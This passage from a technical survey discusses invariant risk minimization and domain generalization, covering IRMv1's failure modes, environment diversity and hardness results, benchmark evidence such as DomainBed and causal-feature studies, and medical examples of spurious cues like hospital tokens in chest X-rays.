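The theorem proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training a network would produce it. The construction also needs environments different enough that a predictor can tell from the input alone whether it is near the training data. Kamath and colleagues note that the environments in the construction barely overlap. In Colored MNIST, every combination of shape and color occurs in every environment, so there is no unfamiliar region where a predictor could switch to using color. The result matters more for cases like a new hospital with different scanners, whose images might all lie outside the familiar region.

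### Where IRMv1 differs from IRM

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that doesn't depend on high dimensions or on too few environments. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, x₁ for shape and x₂ for color, and changed the validities. Shape is now right 90% of the time everywhere. Color is right 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test. Each method learns a predictor of the form φ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with these weights and squared-error losses:

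| Method | Weight on shape | Weight on color | Loss at 80% | Loss at 75% | Loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited λ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Full IRM drops color. IRMv1 gives color more weight than ordinary training does, and its test loss is the highest of the three.

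A short calculation explains why. Let a be the correlation between shape and label, here 0.8, and let b be the correlation between color and label in a given environment. IRMv1's penalty is zero when the average of φ² equals the average of φ·y, which means

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b.

This has to hold for two different values of b. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂. One solution is w₂ = 0, which drops color. The other is w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625, and substituting it back gives w₂ = ±0.33. With the positive value, both sides of the equation equal 0.5 + 0.33b, whatever b is. The penalty is therefore zero in every possible environment, including the reversed one, and no number of extra environments would change that. (Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, supplied this derivation.)

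The gap arises because IRMv1 tests only whether multiplying all of the predictor's outputs by the same number would improve it. The predictor outputs 0.96 when both cues point to +1, and 0.29 when shape points to +1 and color to −1. In the 80% environment, the correct averages are 0.95 and 0.38, so the first output is slightly too high and the second is too low. Multiplying both by the same number wouldn't help, because the two errors cancel. Full IRM lets the classifier be any function of φ, so it could lower one output and raise the other, and the best way to do so would differ between environments. Having the network output several numbers and putting a linear classifier on top doesn't close the gap, because this version accepts exactly the same predictors.

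With squared error, the extra solution exists only when shape is right more than about 85% of the time, so it doesn't arise in the original Colored MNIST, where shape is right 75% of the time. Where it does exist, IRMv1 selects it over full IRM's answer if color's average validity in training is above about 71%. All three predictors in the table give the same yes-or-no answers because shape outweighs color in each, so the reversal damages their confidence but not their accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 did about as badly as ordinary training, although the calculation predicts it should do worse. The predicted gap became clearer when the network processed shape and color separately.

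Finite samples cause a further problem. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes IRM in practice as "doubly underspecified", because a developer sees only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. Even a perfectly stable cue will appear to vary a little in such samples. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by changing the validity of shape from 75% in all three environments to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, with similar small changes to color. With the exact statistics, IRMv1 with unlimited λ learns to use shape. With the altered ones, it rejects both cues and always answers zero. A finite λ tolerates some of this noise, but too small a λ reduces the method to ordinary training, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the value.

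### Environment diversity

Comparing environments can expose a misleading cue only if its correlation with the label differs among them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM on text classification, generated training sets in which misleading cues had different strengths. Developers who collect data from a few hospitals can't control those strengths. If color agreed with the label on 85% of images in both training environments of Colored MNIST, the two would be statistically identical, and color would look as stable as shape.

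Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure diversity with a parameter γ (unrelated to the γ of anchor regression). Let m_ej be the average of unstable feature j in environment e among examples with the same stable features. Then

γ² = E[ max_j (max_e m_ej − min_e m_ej)² ],

where the expectation is over the stable features. In words, take the unstable feature whose average differs most between environments, and measure the size of that difference.

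Zhou and colleagues study a linear model in which each unstable feature equals the label times an environment-specific factor, plus noise. If the factors are the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the stable features by comparison, because all the environments have the same distribution. If the factors do vary, there is a critical number of examples per environment,

n* = C · k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

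where d is the total number of features, k the number of stable dimensions, |E| the number of environments and C a constant that depends on things like the noise level. Well below n*, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. Well above it, some method (not necessarily a fast one) finds the stable features with an error that shrinks as data accumulates.

The 1/γ² comes from sampling error. The error in an average of n examples is proportional to 1/√n, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many examples. If the validities of color in Colored MNIST were 82.5% and 87.5% instead of 80% and 90%, a developer would need roughly four times as many images to notice the difference. Doubling the number of environments without making them more diverse halves the number of examples needed from each, so the total stays the same.

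A large γ isn't enough, because it reflects only the feature that varies most. In the example with means of 2y and y, both unstable features vary between environments but their sum doesn't. The formula for n* therefore assumes that every combination of unstable features varies by an amount comparable to γ. This requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of unstable features, which matches the threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Fewer can suffice if the unstable features vary in a simpler pattern.

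In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features identified correctly from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, increasing the number of examples per environment from 200 to 2,000 raised that share from 70% to 100%. Their evidence from real photographs is harder to interpret because, for two image datasets, the misleading cue had a weaker overall correlation with the label in the "high diversity" condition, which would help any training method.

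They suggest checking diversity before training by computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and finding the range of those correlations. They summarize the results with the median range over all features. A developer who suspects one cue should look at the individual ranges, since the median can be low even when a few features are unstable.

### When the search itself is too hard

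Even with enough data and diverse environments, finding the stable cues can take too much computation. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified version of the problem is NP-hard. The task is to decide, given the exact covariances of some variables and an outcome in two environments, whether any set of those variables has a best linear predictor that is nonzero and the same in both. A fast algorithm that always answered correctly would also give fast solutions to many other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

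We can't judge the variables one at a time, because the best weight on one depends on which others are in the set. Depending on the set, an unstable variable can look stable or a stable one unstable. Each additional variable doubles the number of possible sets, so 40 variables give about a trillion.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a different barrier exists for randomly generated data. They start from a problem in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few of the many features. For each environment, they draw new samples and add one unstable feature, made from the label, an environment-specific factor and noise. An exhaustive search can find the hidden combination with a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm that came close to finding it would also solve the original problem.

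The result therefore assumes that the original problem has no fast solution. Zhou and colleagues motivate this hypothesis with the *planted clique* problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Many researchers believe that problem is hard, but Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their hypothesis follows directly from known results about it. Some similar problems are easy. For example, if the hidden combination shows up directly in each feature's covariance with the label, estimating those covariances can be enough to find it.

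In this construction, the unstable feature is easy to detect because its covariance with the label differs between environments. The theorem mainly concerns the harder problem of finding the stable cue that should replace it.

Both barriers concern worst cases, and much real data may be easier. Zhou and colleagues list conditions under which faster methods work, for instance when simple correlations that vary between environments are enough to identify the unstable features. They count Colored MNIST as roughly such a case, since color is its only strongly varying feature. In their simulations, which usually had 4 stable features among 20, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. The simulated datasets contained many decoys that looked nearly stable, but didn't use the construction from the proof.

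### Hard to find, or the wrong target?

If IRM does badly in a new environment, training may have failed to find the stable predictor the developer needs, or it may have found the stable predictor when a different one would have worked better. More diverse training environments or a better objective would help in the first case but not in the second.

A developer can sometimes distinguish them by building the stable predictor by hand, as Arjovsky and colleagues did with gray digits. In a version of Colored MNIST that Zhou and colleagues used, a network trained on 500 gray images reached 82% in the new environment, against 72% for IRM and 69% for ordinary training. With 2,000 images, the figures were 93%, 91% and 90%. Here the stable predictor was the right target, and IRM came closer to it with more data. These results don't show how often this holds on realistic benchmarks.

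Gu and colleagues give an example where invariance is the wrong target. In one training environment, 95% of cows and camels stand on their usual background, and in the other 70% do. An invariant predictor ignores the background because those percentages differ. This makes sense if the association might reverse in the next environment, but the background remains useful evidence wherever more than 50% of the animals stand on their usual one. If the photographs are blurry and body shape alone identifies the animal correctly 85% of the time, ignoring the background reduces accuracy by ten percentage points in a new environment like the first. IRM's constraint treats a cue that varies between 70% and 95% in the same way as one that varies between 5% and 95%, although a developer would have much more reason to drop the second.

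Gu and colleagues propose a compromise for linear prediction. Their method minimizes

average squared error + s · Σ_j v_j |b_j|,

where b_j is the weight on variable j, and v_j is a bound on how much including that variable can make predictions vary between environments. At s = 0 this is ordinary least squares. As s grows, the weights on unstable variables shrink, and under suitable conditions the method ends at the invariant predictor. Computing the v_j for every possible set of variables would bring back the exhaustive search, so a second setting limits the size of the sets considered. As with anchor regression, the best s depends on how different the new environment will be.

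Stability can also be too weak a requirement. Kamath and colleagues describe two cues that are equally informative when they appear, whatever the environment, but one appears more often in some environments than in others. IRM can't use both, because their joint relation to the label varies. If the cue with the varying frequency is common in the training environments, IRM selects it because it gives the lower training loss. In the most extreme new environments, that cue hardly ever appears, and the predictor does no better than one that always outputs zero. The other cue would have worked equally well in every environment.

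Finally, a cue that is stable throughout training may not be stable elsewhere. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, shape is right 90% of the time in every training environment, while color is right between 70% and 100% of the time, depending on the environment. Beyond the training range, color is still right 70% of the time, but shape falls steadily from 90% toward zero. A developer who compared the training environments would keep shape and drop color, even with infinitely many environments to compare.

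## Do models that drop unstable cues do better in new settings?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and similar methods are meant to improve accuracy in new environments by dropping cues that vary between training environments. Researchers have tested these methods on many datasets since 2020, and ordinary training on every available cue has usually done as well or better. They disagree about whether the problem is with dropping cues or with the datasets.

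### DomainBed

Early papers on new training methods were hard to compare because each used its own networks, data and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test suite called DomainBed, with nine training methods and seven image datasets. Each dataset has several environments. PACS, for instance, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained networks on the others and tested them on the hidden one. They tried 20 random tuning settings for each combination of method and hidden environment and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

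Ordinary training averaged 67.0% in the hidden environments, compared with 67.2% for the best specialized method, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO, a worst-case method. On PACS, ordinary training reached 85.7%, while the best published result from a specialized method had been 84.5%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes the earlier gains largely to inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms.

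But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ordinary training did suppress some cues. For all datasets except the two made from handwritten digits, they randomly cropped, flipped and recolored the training images and turned about 10% of them gray. They describe this as a kind of feature removal, since it teaches a network to ignore the features these changes disturb. A developer who already suspects a cue is unstable can weaken it this way without comparing environments.

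The results for Colored MNIST differ from those for the other six datasets. The table compares them with the average of those six, under two ways of choosing among the 20 settings.

| Settings chosen by accuracy in | Method | Colored MNIST | Other six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | Ordinary training | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| Training environments | IRM | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| Hidden environment | Ordinary training | 58.5% | 70.7% |
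| Hidden environment | IRM | 70.2% | 69.0% |

DomainBed tests on each of the three Colored MNIST environments in turn, after training on the other two. Color is right 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in these environments. When the 10% environment is the test, a network trained the ordinary way relies on color and should score about 10%, as before. When either of the others is the test, color is right at most half the time in the combined training data, so the network should learn shape and score up to 75%. These three scores average 53%, close to what all nine methods got.

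As in Arjovsky and colleagues' original experiment, IRM did well only when its settings were chosen by looking at the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

Adding the right environment can matter more than changing the training method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that several methods still failed in the reversed environment after the researchers added one where color is right 70% of the time. When they instead added one where color is right 20% of the time, accuracy in the reversed environment came much closer to accuracy elsewhere. The difference arises because color's pooled validity is 80% with the first addition, above shape's 75%, but only 63% with the second.

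On the other six datasets, IRM did slightly worse than ordinary training even with settings chosen in the hidden environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that a new environment in these datasets changes how the images look but probably not which label goes with which image. If so, there may be little for IRM to correct. Zhou and colleagues suggest instead that the shifts in such datasets are subtle and spread over many features, which makes unstable cues hard for fast methods to find.

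### Causal features in tabular data

DomainBed compared training methods, so a poor result could mean that a method had failed to find the stable cues. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by selecting the cues by hand. According to the theory behind IRM, the causes of an outcome should relate to it the same way in every environment, so a model that uses only causes should do well in new ones. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting unemployment, voting or death in hospital.

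They classified each task's features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. In one task, a model predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the environments are racial groups. Of the task's 25 features, 4 are causal, 17 are arguably causal (including those 4) and 6 are anti-causal.

- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue. Examples are education and former smoking.
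- **Arguably causal:** the feature plausibly affects the outcome, but the effect is uncertain or may also run the other way. Obesity can lead to diabetes, for example, and insulin treatment can cause weight gain.
- **Anti-causal:** the outcome affects the feature. Diabetes raises the risk of high blood pressure and heart disease.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of features. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate, within statistical error, both in the training environments and in new ones. Their accuracy usually dropped no more in new environments than that of models with only causal features, and in seven tasks it dropped significantly less. The exception was hospital mortality, where the models with only causal features had a smaller drop because they predicted the most common label for everyone.

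In the new environment, the plotted accuracies range from roughly 60% to 80% in the income task, but only from about 82.5% to 83.5% in the diabetes task. Both ranges include a predictor that always gives the same answer, so the choice of features could change accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points for income and about one for diabetes.

In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment. Models that used only the anti-causal features did no better than a constant answer in the training environments, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new one. Nastl and Hardt could test IRM and four other causally motivated methods on eight of the tasks, and no method beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features on any of these tasks.

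The sets of causal features were often very small. For hospital mortality, Nastl and Hardt kept 5 features out of 7,491, and in seven of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label. A model this weak would do worse than one with all the features unless the shift were severe. So the experiment is good evidence against using only well-established causes, but weaker evidence on whether to drop a few cues that a developer has reason to distrust.

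### Which features shifted

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the causal features in these tasks were not the stable ones. They examined the three datasets with the largest gaps between models using causal features and models using all features, relying on Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of each feature's concept shift. In the income task, place of birth and race counted as causal but shifted a lot. In a task about public health insurance, the same was true of age and difficulties with memory or sight. Many of the non-causal features hardly shifted, so a model that used them kept some reliable cues that the causal model lacked.

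Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or hidden factors disturbed the relationships. Nastl and Hardt suggest that real causal effects may differ from place to place. They cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California. Under all three explanations, a causal label assigned from background knowledge was a poor guide to stability in these datasets.

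To show when a causal predictor would win, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the feature they call causal, r is a set of features they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. In training, s = 1. With s = 1 in the test as well, a linear model that used all the features beat one that used only x. With s = −1, which reverses the effect of r, the model with only x won.

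We can work out how large the shift has to be. Suppose that x and r are independent with mean zero, that there is plenty of training data, and that V is the variance of b·r in training. The expected squared errors in the new environment are then

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²·V
only x: 1 + s²·V.

At s = −1, the error is 1 + 4V for the model that keeps r and 1 + V for the model that drops it. The two models have equal error at s = 0.5, so dropping r helps only if its relation to the outcome loses more than half its strength.

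The only difference between x and r in the equation, though, is that the coefficient on r changes, which doesn't make x more causal. The simulation therefore shows that a stable feature can beat an unstable one under a large shift, regardless of which is a cause.

Some evidence from real data also favors using causal information. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an estimated causal graph to guide how it builds new features for tabular data. On census data, the system kept 91% to 95% of its original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a rival method guided by correlations did worse than a model with no added features. CAFE used causal structure only as a soft preference, so its success does not contradict the failure of models restricted to causal features.

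### Hidden confounders

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the advantage of extra features to *hidden confounders*, unrecorded factors that influence both the features and the outcome. In a task about predicting who receives food stamps, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who gets the benefit. If the data don't record those policies, the relationship between income and food stamps can change from state to state even though the underlying causes work the same way everywhere.

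A non-causal feature can help by carrying information about a hidden factor that affects the outcome. Suppose the outcome rises by one unit for each unit of a hidden factor u, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in training. In a new environment, the mean of u rises to 2, so a model with no information about u will predict 2 units too low on average. Now add a feature z that has no effect on the outcome but equals u plus noise of variance 1. The best weight on z in training is 0.5. Since z also averages 2 in the new environment, the model's predictions rise by 1 on average, which halves its average error.

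A non-causal cue z is useful when the hidden factor u changes, as long as the relation between z and u stays the same. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a feature that correlates positively with a hidden factor in one environment and negatively in the other. The model's squared error in the second environment was about 18 times its training error, and more training data didn't reduce this ratio.

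Reddy and colleagues also analyze the problem with information theory, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They show that the information a model's predictions give about the label equals:

- the information its features give about the label within an environment,
- plus half the difference between environments in the features and half the difference in the labels,
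- minus half the difference in the features among examples with the same label,
- minus half the difference in the labels among examples with the same features, which is concept shift,
- minus any information in the features that the predictions fail to use.

Methods such as IRM try to reduce some of the differences between environments. Reddy and colleagues argue that under hidden confounding the four terms for these differences cancel out, so a model should learn the relationships within each environment instead of one that holds in all of them.

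The cancellation can't hold in general. In the pneumonia example, the metal token doesn't help predict pneumonia within a single hospital, but it does in the pooled data. The four terms must then add up to more than zero. Reddy and colleagues' measurements of concept shift are also hard to interpret, because seven of the eight values are close to 2 and a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. Their explanation of why extra features help doesn't depend on either point.

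They also measured how accurate several methods were in new environments, averaging over tabular datasets from the benchmark that Nastl and Hardt used. Boosting combines many small decision trees into one predictor.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
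| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

IRM did far worse than boosting with every set of features. These figures are averages over five random settings, so they may understate what careful tuning could achieve. For boosting, nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features to the causal ones. The remaining features added only 0.3 points, and the neural network and group DRO did slightly worse with them. These results support keeping features that might be causes much more strongly than they support keeping every feature.

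### Accuracy on the line

Researchers often train many models on the same data and plot each one's accuracy in the training environments against its accuracy in a new one. The points tend to lie near a rising line (after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%), a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Some researchers take this pattern as evidence that harmful cues are rare, because a model that gained training accuracy from such a cue should lose accuracy elsewhere.

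Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that the pattern shows a flaw in the tests. If relying on unstable cues doesn't hurt in the new environment, the test can't reveal which models rely on them, and ordinary training will do well. They derive conditions under which a shift would reveal such reliance, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined show the pattern. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), one such condition is that the non-causal correlation reverses in the new environment or becomes much weaker relative to the noise.

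Colored MNIST can illustrate the argument. Suppose each model follows color on a fraction t of images, chosen at random, and shape on the rest. Color is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data and v% of the time in the new environment, and shape is right 75% of the time in both. The accuracies in percent are

training: 75 + 10t
new environment: 75 + (v − 75)·t.

If v is 80, accuracy rises with t in both environments, so the models lie on a rising line even though color has become less valid. If v is 10, accuracy in the new environment falls from 75% to 10% as t goes from 0 to 1. The line slopes downward when v is below 75, because color is then less valid than shape. A rising line among these models would therefore mean that color is still the better cue, but not that it is stable.

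Real models also differ in general skill. Greater skill raises accuracy in both settings, which can hide the effect of a harmful cue. A falling line, where models with higher accuracy in the original setting tend to have lower accuracy in the new one, is ambiguous too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to produce one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports falling lines on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, and on four of five other datasets.

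Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case in which rising accuracy on familiar data would be misleading. In a set of lung X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung often already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube would do well on similar data but could miss the condition in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

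Salaudeen and Koyejo recommend choosing benchmarks without accuracy on the line, which makes sense for testing whether a method has removed a harmful cue. But a benchmark chosen because its cues fail can't show how often cues fail in practice, and it will favor blanket suppression of cues. If the existing datasets are typical of the places where people will use a model, the success of ordinary training on them is a fair result. However, there is some evidence that these datasets are too narrow. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* notes that measures of covariate and concept shift introduced with NICO++, a later collection of 200,000 images, showed that earlier datasets covered only a small range of shifts.

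### Subsets where better models do worse

A rising line for a whole test set can also conceal a falling one for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for such parts:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same data and measure each one's accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
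2. Record which examples from the new environment each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracies have the most negative correlation with their accuracies in training environments.
4. Check the result on models that were not part of the search.

The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
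|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camera traps at a new site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

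The correlation was 0.86 across all the X-rays but −0.60 for the selected 77%. The selected patients differed from the rest in sex, race, some lung conditions and how often they had medical devices such as tubes. At the new camera-trap site, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the others looked more like the training data, with bobcats centered in the frame in daylight.

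Because the search selected for negative correlations, some of those it turned up could be accidents of selection. Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero in subsets of the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The negative correlation weakened but didn't disappear when the models used for the check had different architectures from those used for the search.

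A reversed subset doesn't show which cue is responsible. If two hospitals label borderline X-rays differently, a model that has learned the first hospital's convention better than others will agree less often with the second hospital's labels. This would produce the same pattern without any misleading object in the image. Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what distinguished the selected images, but the descriptions were unreliable.

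The reversal is also specific to models trained on the same data. Vision-language models, which classify these images without training on the dataset, had positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this isn't evidence of robustness, because both sets of images may be unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data.

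The better models do worse on a large subset of the X-rays but are still more accurate overall, because their gains on the remaining images outweigh the losses. For example, a model that loses one percentage point on the selected 77% must gain more than 3.3 points on the other 23% to come out ahead. A hospital whose patients resemble the selected group would still be better off with a model that ranks lower on average.

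### What average accuracy shows about one cue

Average accuracy in new environments is the right measure for choosing between two complete models if the test data resemble the settings where the model will be used and all errors are equally bad. It is much less informative about a particular cue, because whether following a cue beats ignoring it depends on how often the cue holds, as in the earlier comparison of policies for Colored MNIST. A result from one test set may therefore not apply where the cue fails more often.

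A developer can avoid this problem by measuring accuracy separately where the cue holds and where it fails. If those accuracies are A_hold and A_fail, and the cue fails on a fraction m of cases, the model's accuracy is

(1 − m)·A_hold + m·A_fail.

If the two accuracies stay the same, they are enough to compare the models for any m. But the developer needs to know what the cue is and needs labeled examples where it fails.

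Comparisons between large sets of features don't isolate the effect of a single cue either. Restricting the diabetes model to causal features removes 21 of its 25 features, including stable ones. Nastl and Hardt came closer to testing individual features by removing or adding one at a time, and by training on 500 random subsets for each task. Hardly any smaller set beat the full one, except in the task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. In that task, every set that did better left out the skill the question tested. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the outcome, and Nastl and Hardt couldn't explain why removing it helped.

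## Does knowing why a cue works show where it will hold?

Nastl and Hardt used background knowledge to label features as causal, but the labels were a poor guide to which features would stay stable. Medical researchers have sometimes gone further and traced how one cue came to predict an outcome. An explanation that specific can show where the cue will stop working, and sometimes that using the cue will make it unreliable.

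### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable if-then rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the data was real. Asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

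Whether asthma is a valid cue for low risk therefore depends on what the prediction is for. Suppose that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, while among those with asthma, 5% die with intensive care and 20% die at home. (About 11% of all patients died in one of the project's datasets, but the other two figures are invented.) An insurer forecasting deaths at a hospital that gives all its asthmatic patients intensive care should use the 5% figure. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs the 20% figure, which it can't learn from its records if it has never sent such a patient home. Caruana (2022) makes the same distinction, saying the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

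If the hospital did send asthmatic patients home because of their 5% death rate, that rate would rise to 20%. A model trained on the new data would recommend admitting them, their death rate would fall to 5% again, and the next model would recommend sending them home. Each model would be accurate on its own data but wrong about what happens when the hospital follows its advice.

The cue can also hold after a partial change. If a share k of asthmatic patients still gets intensive care, the death rate among all asthmatic patients is 20 − 15k percent. Asthma then indicates a risk below 11% as long as k is above 60%.

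The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so 0.5 is chance.) The researchers still chose logistic regression. They knew ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home.

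Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. It found the asthma pattern again and also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, suggests that the old neural networks had probably learned the chest-pain pattern as well, but nobody knew because the rule-based method had produced no such rule.

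An expert can repair the readable model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it. Deleting it would give an asthmatic patient roughly the same risk as a similar patient without asthma, which is 11% in the example and still far below 20%. Redrawing the curve could correct this, but the expert would need medical knowledge from outside the data to choose the right height. A model retrained without the asthma feature could still learn the same pattern from related features such as wheezing.

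### The timing of laboratory tests

The record of a blood test shows both the result and that a doctor wanted the test at that moment. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well each predicts survival, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For each of 272 kinds of test, they picked one test per patient at random and predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later. All the models used the patient's age, sex and race. Some also used the test result, while others used the hour and day of the week of the test and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind.

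The timing of a test predicted survival better than its result for 118 of the 174 kinds of test where either helped. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at that hour. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test ordered then is a bad sign even if the result is normal. For 211 kinds of test, patients who had the test were less likely to survive than those who didn't. They were more likely to survive for 22 kinds, including cholesterol tests, which these hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups.

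Agniel and colleagues argue against treating such patterns as noise, because they reflect a doctor's experience and intuition, which may not appear anywhere else in the record. But they warn that a model built this way might work only at the two hospitals and would need updating as practices changed. If a hospital began drawing blood from every inpatient at 4 a.m., the hour of a blood test would no longer indicate which inpatients their doctors were worried about.

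The explanation is also incomplete, because whether a patient was in the hospital or visiting a clinic accounted for only part of the link between the hour and survival. Some test results also follow a natural daily rhythm, which would carry over to other hospitals better than doctors' schedules would.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

The pneumonia classifier that recognized hospitals by metal tokens comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. A network trained to identify each image's source was correct for more than 99.9% of them.

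A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the NIH. Ranking the combined images by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. Much of the network's apparent skill therefore probably came from telling the hospitals apart, which doesn't help a doctor decide which patients within a hospital have pneumonia.

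Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, in which 5% overall had pneumonia but the rates at the two sources differed. They tested the networks on new images from the same sources and from a group of hospitals in Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
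|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

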